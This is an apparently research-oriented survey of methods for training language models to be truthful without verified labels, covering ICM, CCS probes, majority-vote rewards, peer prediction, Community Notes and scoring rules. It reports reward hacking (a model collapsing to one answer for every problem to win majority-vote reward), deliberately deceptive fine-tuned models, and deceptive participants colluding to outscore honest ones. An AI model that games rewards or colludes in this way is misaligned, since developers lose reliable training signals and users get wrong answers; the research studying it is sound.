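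Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on the labels and measured accuracy on new examples. They used an 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and for Alpaca, a collection of requests with two responses each. The table gives the percent accuracy for each source of training labels. CCS trains only a probe, so its column gives the accuracy of the best probe.

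| Task | ICM | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | Not tested |

ICM came within about a point of the benchmarks' own labels. On Alpaca it beat human labels, but these came from one crowd worker per example, while the test counted the majority view of four people as correct. Models learn typical opinion from web text, so a method that recovers it should do well on such a test. The blog task has an objective answer, which human annotators got right only about 60% of the time.

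The TruthfulQA result seems the most encouraging for truthfulness, because the benchmark targets common misconceptions. However, its reference answers came mostly from Wikipedia, so the training text probably contained many of the corrections too. Correcting an error is presumably much harder for ICM when nearly every text repeats it. The models may also have seen the benchmark in training. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this, but they note that the untuned model scored only about 60% when asked directly.

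In an ablation, Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes, and the models learned less from it. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes are likely to follow a pattern, and training on them would make the model more confident in errors it already had.

ICM can't find a concept that the model lacks or doesn't associate with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than chance, as expected. ICM would also be unable to find a fact that never appeared in the training text.

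Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model, which scores answers, for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant matched one based on professional human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model gave those scores, so they don't measure truthfulness directly. Of the two reward models used in training, the one with human labels was better on average. It scored 66% on two difficult test sets where most other reward models were close to chance.

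### Training on the model's own confidence

ICM produces labels for existing claims, but a developer can also reward a model for writing claims it is sure of. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 with biographies and answers to medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each text into claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The model being trained answered each question 20 times. If its most common answer came up 17 times, the claim received a score of 0.85. Fine-tuning then favoured the text with the higher average score in each pair of texts.

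Training Llama-2 with its own confidence as the signal raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 70.1% to 84.6%. Checking the claims against Wikipedia instead raised it to 89.5%. On medical questions, confidence raised accuracy from 63.5% to 70.4%, and Wikipedia raised it to 78.3%. The comparison slightly favors Wikipedia because the evaluation also used Wikipedia. The average number of correct claims per biography fell from 12.2 to 11.3 with confidence, but rose to 17.1 with Wikipedia.

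As described, the score depends on how often the model gives its most common answer, not on whether the text agrees with that answer. A biography that called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist would score well on that claim if the model answered "cello" 19 times out of 20. The method therefore mainly teaches a model to write about subjects on which its answers are consistent. That would still remove many invented details, which tend to vary from sample to sample, but not a misconception that the model repeats every time.

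The probes in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* offer another form of self-judgement, though not a fully unsupervised one. The paper also tried other ways of filtering the model's own text. For Mistral-7B-Instruct's biographies, where training on Wikipedia text had given 55%, the results were:

| Claims kept from the model's own text | Supported claims after training |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 53% |
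| Those that Wikipedia supports | 70% |
| Those that the probe marks as true | 77% |

The probe's selection contained more errors than Wikipedia's but still produced the more accurate model. Combining the model's own text with the probe gave the highest accuracy for all three models on all three subjects, though for one model the lead on book and film plots was only 0.1 points. The likely explanation is that training a model on a true claim it has no internal support for also teaches it to assert other unsupported claims, many of which will be false. Consistent with this, filtering by the probe generally helped most with rare people and topics.

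Self-judgement is therefore a good tool against invented falsehoods, but it reduces coverage. The Mistral model declined to write 29% of the biographies after this training, compared with 1% before. The paper notes that a model may have less information about people from some groups and so learn to decline more often when asked about them.

### Majority votes and their collapse

Reinforcement learning can apply the same idea thousands of times in a row. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise, so training never used the correct answer.

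A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose that on 70 of 100 problems, the model's most common answer is right and appears in 60% of its attempts. On the other 30, the right answer appears in 20% of attempts and a wrong answer is more common. A single attempt is then right 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%. But the model has learned no new mathematics, and it now gets the other 30 problems wrong every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a reward pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

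On two training sets, the majority reward did about as well as a reward based on correct answers, and at its peak roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on new problems. On a third set, with 17,398 harder problems, accuracy rose at the usual rate for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the majority reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

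This is an optimal strategy under the reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. It is also a worse failure than fixing on the most popular answer to each problem, because the output no longer depends on the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that had been trained, through majority-vote rewards on science questions, to contradict its own correct working. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a wheel, and it received full reward both times.

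Stopping training early prevents the collapse, but Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which again requires verified labels. The early gains may also depend partly on the choice of model. Wen and colleagues cite findings that Qwen models, but not Llama models, improve on some benchmarks even with random rewards, probably because test problems had leaked into Qwen's training text. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which appeared this month, states that the conditions under which label-free training works are still unsettled.

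### The 2026 stress tests

Most of the encouraging results come from convenient datasets, in which truth is usually the most prominent feature, about half the examples are true, and every example has a definite answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested what happens when one of these conditions fails. They compared CCS and PCA probes with "bootstrapped" prompting, in which a model labels some examples, those labels are added to its next prompt, and it labels again. Earlier work had found that bootstrapped labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model.

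They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which uses labels only on a task where they take almost no effort to produce. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on much harder claims. The hope is that the probe learns a general direction for truth that also applies where nobody can supply labels.

To test prominent distractions, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was better. They then changed the pairs in one of three ways, always favouring or altering one of the two solutions at random:

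| Added cue | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| "A professor said the answer is..." | More than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points of the original |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Within 2 points of the original |

The professor's opinion did the most damage. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. The opinion cue is also the most worrying of the three for factual training, because web text contains many opinions from people with titles, and a labelling method that follows them would reward deference.

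The next test used LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method's predictions still did when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. A developer who used those predictions as accuracy labels would be training the model to have a political preference. The same happened with comments from a news site, where most methods predicted toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

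CCS and PCA gave mixed results when the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set varied from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, both methods did significantly worse than with a balanced set. This makes sense because every "true" text is then right and every "false" text is wrong, so subtracting the averages removes the information about truth along with the effect of the word. By the same reasoning, they should also fail when all the solutions are incorrect, but they did as well as with a balanced set or better. Nobody seems to have explained the difference. It matters in practice because most claims in a good reference work are true.

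The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give the normative claims scores in the middle and keep extreme scores for the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and measured

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on the mathematics and Var(X) is the variance over an equal mixture of both kinds of claim. If the two kinds had the same average and the mathematics scores had nine times the variance, the result would be 90%. If their scores had identical distributions, it would be 50%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method came out below 60%.

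Some of those methods ranked a random correct mathematical solution above a random incorrect one more than 80% of the time, yet their scores were nearly as confident on gun rights as on arithmetic. CCS failed differently, by separating the mathematics from the politics, because the two kinds of text look so different. Canavan and colleagues concede that this mixture is unrealistic. But a large web crawl does mix facts with values, and training would treat a confidently scored value judgment as a fact.

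### What ensembles and easy tasks repaired

If the most prominent feature is often the wrong one, a developer could find several and combine them. Canavan and colleagues combined either random probes or the leading PCA directions, 128 or 256 at a time, in two ways. In consensus weighting, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. In easy-to-hard weighting, each probe's weight depended on how well it ranked the easy statements about numbers. With their settings, a probe that ranked 90% of pairs correctly would count about 55 times as much as one that performed at chance.

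Ensembles of PCA probes helped most clearly on LIAR. With a prompt about accuracy, they were the only methods whose predictions didn't match political leaning better than they matched accuracy. But on the mixture of mathematics and politics, the PCA ensemble with easy-to-hard weights ranked the mathematics worse than some other methods did, and no ensemble fixed the overconfidence.

Easy-to-hard training avoids the problem of unbalanced data because it never uses the unlabelled examples, but it didn't avoid the problem of prominence. On LIAR, the probe trained on numbers still predicted political leaning better than accuracy, presumably because statements about numbers can't train it to ignore politics. Training a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together helped only sometimes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes another fix, which groups similar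 pairs of texts and removes each group's average. Canavan and colleagues tried this fix against the professor's opinion, and it made no appreciable difference.

Llama 3.1 8B is small by 2026 standards, and truth may be more prominent in larger models. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than the benchmark's labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. But larger models also represent other people's beliefs in more detail, so it isn't obvious that truth would become more prominent relative to those beliefs.

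Canavan and colleagues worry most about unnoticed failures, because a developer without labels can't measure how accurate a label-free method is. This is a serious problem for tasks beyond human ability, but for ordinary factual claims a developer can check a sample. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, 1,000 verified labels would cost $7,500, enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points. The sample has to come from the claims the method will label, because a high score on school mathematics wouldn't have revealed the failure on LIAR.

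## Can other people's reports or later events supply the signal?

A model that repeats the same misconception every time can't correct it using only its own outputs, so the correction has to come from outside. Reports from other people or models are available immediately for almost any claim, but they can all contain the same error. Later events avoid that problem, but they settle only a small fraction of claims.

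### Scoring one report by another

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains why paying people for agreeing, the obvious way to reward reports, fails. Suppose a buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has an excellent record. The buyer still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so if eBay paid for agreement, she would expect to earn more by reporting a good one herself.

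Their alternative, peer prediction, rewards a report for how well it helps to predict someone else's report. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A good experience is had by 85% of buyers of a high-quality product and 45% of buyers of a low-quality one, or 65% overall. The website knows these figures and uses each buyer's rating to forecast the next buyer's experience. After a "good" rating, the next buyer has a 71% chance of a good experience, and after a "bad" rating, 54%. The first buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the next buyer's actual rating.

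As with the next-token loss, a forecast does best on average under this score when its probabilities match the true ones. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. A buyer who has had a bad experience should put the next buyer's chance of a good one at 54%, so her expected scores are:

"bad" (honest): 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

"good" (false): 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

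Honest reporting earns a buyer more, even though the next rating will probably be "good". This holds only if the buyers and the site agree on the probabilities, one buyer's experience carries information about another's, and the next buyer is honest. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by deviating while everyone else sticks to it. But a system can have more than one equilibrium.

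### Agreement without information

Suppose every buyer always says "good". Each then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. A buyer who said "bad" instead would score ln 0.54, or −0.62. So always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honesty and takes no effort. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes this as a flaw of the early mechanisms in general.

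Later mechanisms compare reports on many items and subtract the agreement expected anyway, so someone who says "good" about everything earns nothing for agreeing. But *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that in a large class of mechanisms, honest reporting can't earn a strictly higher reward than jointly swapping the labels. If everyone says "true" for false and "false" for true, their reports predict each other just as well as honest reports would. CCS has the same ambiguity, since its loss doesn't determine which group of texts is true.

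Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out a more practical problem. Students grading each other's essays can read them carefully or just glance at their length and grammar. If everyone grades by grammar, the grades may agree more than careful grades would. Gao and colleagues prove that a mechanism that uses only the reports, without prior knowledge of how the different signals are distributed, can't guarantee that careful, honest grading earns everyone the highest reward, because it can't distinguish the intended signal from the easier one. Experiments with people have had mixed results, with participants reporting truthfully in some of the studies that Gao and colleagues cite and colluding on uninformative reports in another.

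Language models share many signals that take little effort to detect, such as fluency, length and an official tone. They can also reach an uninformative equilibrium without deliberate coordination. When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, training eventually led it to give nearly the same answer to every problem.

### The surprisingly popular answer

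A developer may want to get the right answer from a crowd that is mostly wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

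Respondents also predicted how others would vote. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted. The "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted, so here it chooses "no".

The rule works in an idealised model where people know how the vote would go in each of two possible worlds but don't know which one they are in. Suppose 90% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. Everyone's prediction then lies between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than people predicted on average.

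No method that uses only votes and confidence could do this reliably. Prelec and colleagues prove it with models of two questions that produce identical votes and identical confidence but have different correct answers:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
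| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 real questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predicted votes were close to an even split and so provided little information for the rule to use.

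The study also included an example of correlated error, in which art professionals judged whether modern artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of getting this right, but a majority vote of the panel had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that most art is cheap, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge again with each voter. The surprisingly popular rule partly corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

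The rule can find only the best answer given the respondents' evidence, so it could not select Harrisburg if none of them had heard of it. Respondents can also manipulate the rule by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec's earlier "Bayesian truth serum" deals with this by scoring predictions for accuracy and scoring each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share.

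The main difficulty with training data is that web text contains votes but very few predictions of votes. Someone who writes "contrary to popular belief, ambulances in Japan are free" provides both, but most writers state only what they think, so a developer would have to collect the predictions separately.

### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Their slides use a puzzle to introduce the idea that a better-informed reasoner can predict a worse-informed one, but not the other way round. The puzzle asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that many others will say three, while someone who believes it is three is unlikely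 to guess that others will say four.

Their method compares the answers of several models, which they call participants. For each pair, a separate "expert" model estimates how likely the second participant was to give the answer it gave, with and without seeing the first participant's answer. The first participant's reward is

log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

added up over all other participants and experts. The expert's prompt presents the participants as two students, Alice and Bob. It shows both students' answers to three earlier questions and Alice's answer to the new one, and the program then computes the probability of the exact text of Bob's answer.

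Subtracting the second term removes the reward for saying something predictable. In the buyer example, honest ratings would earn an average of about 0.015, while buyers who always said "good" would earn nothing, provided the expert recognized that they were doing so. If the expert still expected honest ratings, each of these buyers would earn ln(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09, which is about six times the reward for honesty.

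The first theorem in the paper assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, and that the experts also earn a reward for accurate probabilities. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Some may give the same reward, as swapping the labels does. A shared prior is unrealistic, so the second theorem allows different priors, provided they come from the same population and there is a limit to how much they differ. With enough participants and experts, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by reporting dishonestly. Neither theorem rules out gains from several participants lying together.

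Qiu and colleagues tested the method in training by first fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then had copies of the model, including a deceptive one, answer questions from 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM, a model with 0.135 billion parameters. Further training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy without using reference answers. This training also worked better than asking a judge model to grade the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

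In a separate test on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models tended to get higher scores. Weak experts often worked better than strong ones. The correlation between the scores and whether individual answers were correct was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A judge model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone and so learns little from the participants, while a weak expert relies on them heavily, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. They recommend using a small set of labelled questions to choose the expert.

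The results were weakest for ordinary facts. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These figures may rest on few data points, but a reward that correlates negatively with accuracy would train a model to give wrong answers. Collusion was also a problem. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, though not in every case.

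None of this shows that peer prediction can correct errors that all the models share. If every participant has learned from the web that ambulances in Japan cost money, each answer helps the expert predict the others, and a lone participant that said "free" would probably lose reward. In the theorems, an honest participant is one that reports its private answer, whether or not that answer is true. The training experiment is good evidence that peer prediction can restore honesty, but not that it can add knowledge, because the model had known the correct answers before the deceptive fine-tuning. The same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models.

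Some of the paper's other tests used models from different companies, and the method could still tell honest answers from deceptive ones. This diversity probably helps less against misconceptions, because the companies train on much of the same web. It may also not help when one model knows something the others don't. Qiu and colleagues explain in the slides that a participant has no reason to report information that only it has, because that information doesn't help predict anyone else. They propose using a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one who knows, but they describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

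### Agreement across a divide

If shared errors are the problem, a developer could look for reporters whose errors are likely to differ. Community Notes, which X launched in 2021, does something like this. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the model that decides which notes to show. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

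r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The model learns the viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ from the ratings. They are large and have the same sign when a user tends to like notes with that slant. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. Because the model attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint, a note gets a high score only if it appeals to users whatever their viewpoint.

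Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, that μ is 0.4, and that 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have −1. All 90 rate the first note helpful, and all 10 rate it not helpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but the model fits the split as a difference in viewpoint, with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.1. A second note averages 0.8 within each group, so fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.4. The second note ranks higher because its iₙ is higher, even though its average rating is lower.

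Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose letting language models write notes while people remain the only raters. The ratings could then be used to train the models, an approach the team calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft and combine the predictions into an estimate of iₙ, which would serve as the reward. The team warns that a naive version would push every note towards the same bland, safe style, and suggests also rewarding novelty.

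This is a research agenda, and later work has so far taken other approaches. *Better with Experience* (2026) describes a program that writes notes on health claims and learns from its earlier notes. At each step it can search, open a source, write a note, or abstain if the evidence won't support a reliable correction. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" for a reward based on citations. But citations measure popularity, and a paper can collect them without persuading anyone in an opposing camp.

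Whether agreement across a divide is evidence of truth depends on how the two camps make mistakes. Suppose half of all notes are accurate, and each camp approves of 80% of accurate notes and 40% of inaccurate ones. Approval by one camp raises the probability that a note is accurate from 50% to 67%. If the camps' mistakes are independent, approval by both raises it to 80%. If the two camps always approve of the same notes, the second approval leaves it at 67%.

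On a partisan question, agreement between opposed camps should be better evidence than agreement between independent raters, because a bias that leads one camp to accept a false note usually leads the other to reject it. But both camps can share a mistake that has nothing to do with politics, such as the one about Japanese ambulances, so bridging should be much less effective against common misconceptions.

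Training a model on the ratings could also make them weaker evidence of accuracy. Li and colleagues worry that models will learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. If a model's inaccurate notes won approval from each camp 70% of the time instead of 40%, approval by both would raise the probability that a note is accurate only to 57%, even if the camps' mistakes were independent. Li and colleagues suggest having AI systems help raters, with one arguing against a note and another defending it.

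### Rewards for stating one's true confidence

For a question that time will settle, a developer can compare a forecast with the outcome and doesn't need a second reporter. Say that a model gives an event a probability of q, and that y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − y)², and since lower is better, the reward is −(q − y)². If the model's actual belief is p, its expected reward is

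−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. The expected score is therefore highest when the model's stated probability matches its belief. If its belief is 70%, the expected score is −0.21 for an answer of 70% and −0.30 for an answer of 100%.

If a model is rewarded with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its best strategy is to put all the probability on the most likely answer, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. It describes a simple alternative for tasks with a fixed list of options. The program picks an option at random according to the model's probabilities. If the option had probability p, the reward is 1 − p when it is right and −p when it is wrong. An option with a probability of 0.9 gains 0.1 when right and loses 0.9 when wrong,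 which averages out to zero if such options are right 90% of the time. On average, this reward changes the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score.

Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer requires less of the model, because it only has to decide whether to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, the expected reward for answering with confidence c is

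c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2. The drawback is that the reward shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold.

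The two approaches are closely related. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence q, and a program applies every threshold from 0 to 1, treating the model as having answered wherever q is above t. If the program weights each result by 1 − t and adds them up, the total is

½ [y − (y − q)²]

where y is now 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is half of a right-or-wrong reward plus a Brier reward. The combination also closes a loophole. Under the Brier reward alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and get a perfect score. Under the combined reward (leaving out the factor of ½), a model that states its true confidence p can expect p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best to give the answer it thinks most likely. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, report that adding a Brier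 reward to a correctness reward improves both accuracy and calibration.

### Training on resolved forecasts

All of these rewards require claims that somebody has verified as true or false, and resolved forecasts provide them with little effort. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to read a question about a future event and give a probability, with the negative Brier score as the reward. One version gave a reward of −1 when the output contained no readable probability. Another gave −0.25, so failing to answer was penalized exactly as much as a forecast of 50%, which expresses complete uncertainty.

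*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early studies of this kind improved Brier scores by 5–10%, but that forecasts can drift towards 0% and 100% after enough training. The reward encourages honest probabilities, so the drift probably comes from repetition. Each question has only one outcome, and a model that sees the same questions many times can learn the outcomes and become certain of them. Stopping training early helps prevent this.

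*Future-as-Label* (2026) used the logarithmic score instead. It tested the trained model on 500 automatically generated questions and 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The model's forecasts were more accurate and better calibrated than those from prompting or repeated sampling without such training, even when the comparison included much larger models.

The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than using one at all. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used 965 new questions to compare models trained with different rules. Every trained model had a lower Brier score than the original model and was better calibrated. The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score they were trained on, and the logarithmic one was also the best calibrated. Because the models generated different amounts of text in training, and therefore used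 different amounts of computing power, the differences between rules are less reliable than the improvement over the original model.

Xu et al. describe several difficulties with training models on later outcomes. Outcomes arrive late and are few compared with the number of decisions a model makes to reach a forecast. A question that has already resolved may appear in the pretraining text, so the model may remember the answer instead of predicting it. The safest test uses questions that were still open during training. Xu et al. also call for a comparison with a separate calibrator, a program that adjusts a finished model's probabilities, using the same data and computing power. If the calibrator did as well, training on outcomes would have improved how the model states its confidence without improving its judgement.

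### Claims that never resolve

Most claims in a training text are not forecasts. No future event will settle whether Marie Curie was born in 1867, for example. Xu et al. describe a project that generated tens of thousands of forecasting questions from the news, which is a lot for the field, but Olmo 3's training mix may contain tens of billions of checkable claims. Training on events can therefore help with claims that aren't forecasts only if the model learns something that also applies to them.

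Calibration learned from forecasts might carry over to questions about existing facts. A model that has learned to say 60% when it is unsure about an election may also do so when it is unsure about a birthday. The result on Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label* is encouraging because the model had trained on questions from a different process, but the Metaculus questions were still forecasts. Questions that resolve also have clear outcomes that arrive fairly soon and interest someone enough to be recorded, none of which is true of the effect of eggs on heart disease. Calibration also can't supply a missing fact, so a model that has only read the false claim that Japanese ambulances cost money could at best learn to be less sure of it.

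One proposal is to replace the missing event with another report. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) studies markets in which a participant's payment depends on what later participants predict, so no outcome is needed. Like peer prediction, any such market also has an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same uninformative prediction, because nobody gains by being informative if later participants won't be.

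For human reporters, Gao and colleagues found a better solution. A trusted evaluator checks a random share of the items, and the reporter's pay for those items depends on agreement with the evaluator. The reporter gets a fixed amount for the rest. If the checks are frequent enough, reporters do best by assessing items carefully and reporting honestly, whatever other reporters do. This method also needs fewer trusted assessments than combining such assessments with any suitable peer-prediction mechanism Gao and colleagues knew of.

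The solution works less well for training a model. People who don't know which of their reports will be checked have a reason to be careful with all of them. But a model learns nothing from the unchecked claims, because the reward for them is the same whatever it answers. Its improvement would depend on how many verified labels the developer could afford and how well training on the checked claims carried over to the rest.

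## Can the reliability of sources be estimated without knowing which claims are true?

A developer could learn more from a few verified labels by using them to judge sources instead of single claims. Source reliability is the probability that a claim made by a source is true, usually within a given topic and period. A website that was right about the last hundred claims someone checked is probably right about most of its other claims. But nobody has checked any claims on most websites, so a developer needs another way to estimate their reliability.

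Truth discovery methods use the pattern of agreement among sources to estimate together which claims are true and which sources are reliable. The two estimates depend on each other, because a source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. The estimates can still be useful when sources answer many of the same questions and make their mistakes independently.

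### Dawid and Skene's raters

The idea is older than the web. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model of several raters who label the same items when nobody knows the right labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it as a way to combine labels from language models. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with the entries

πᵢⱼ = P(the rater reports label j | the true label is i)

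A cautious fact-checker might call 95% of false claims false but only 70% of true claims true. A "true" verdict from this fact-checker multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.70/0.05, or 14, while a "false" verdict divides them by only about 3.

A program can estimate these matrices by alternating between two steps until the estimates stop changing. It first treats the current matrices as correct and computes the probability of each possible label for each item. It then treats those probabilities as correct and re-estimates the matrices, along with how common each label is. The model assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed, so one rater's mistake on a false claim doesn't make another's more likely.

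### From raters to websites

Websites choose which subjects they cover, and a question such as where someone was born has many possible wrong answers. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) therefore used a different model, from earlier work on combining conflicting databases. In this model, each source has a single accuracy, A. It states the true value with probability A and each of n false values with probability (1 − A)/n.

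Suppose one source with an accuracy of 0.9 says X, and two sources with an accuracy of 0.6 say Y. If X and Y are the only possible answers, n is 1, and the probability of these three reports is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if X is true

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if Y is true

If both answers were equally likely beforehand, X now has a probability of 0.144/0.180, or 0.80. The good source outweighs the two mediocre ones.

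Now suppose there are ten possible false values. Each specific mistake becomes ten times less likely:

0.9 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.00144 if X is true

0.01 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0036 if Y is true

0.01 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.000016 for each of the other nine values

Y now has a probability of 0.69 and X only 0.28, although the sources and their accuracies have not changed. Two mediocre sources that make mistakes independently would rarely choose the same wrong value out of ten, so their agreement is strong evidence.

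But perhaps the second source that says Y copied the first. Its report then adds no information, and the program should drop it. The probability of X returns to 0.79, so one undetected copy had reversed the answer. The risk is greatest for exact dates and figures, because they are easy to copy and have many possible wrong values, which leads the model to give agreement on them extra weight.

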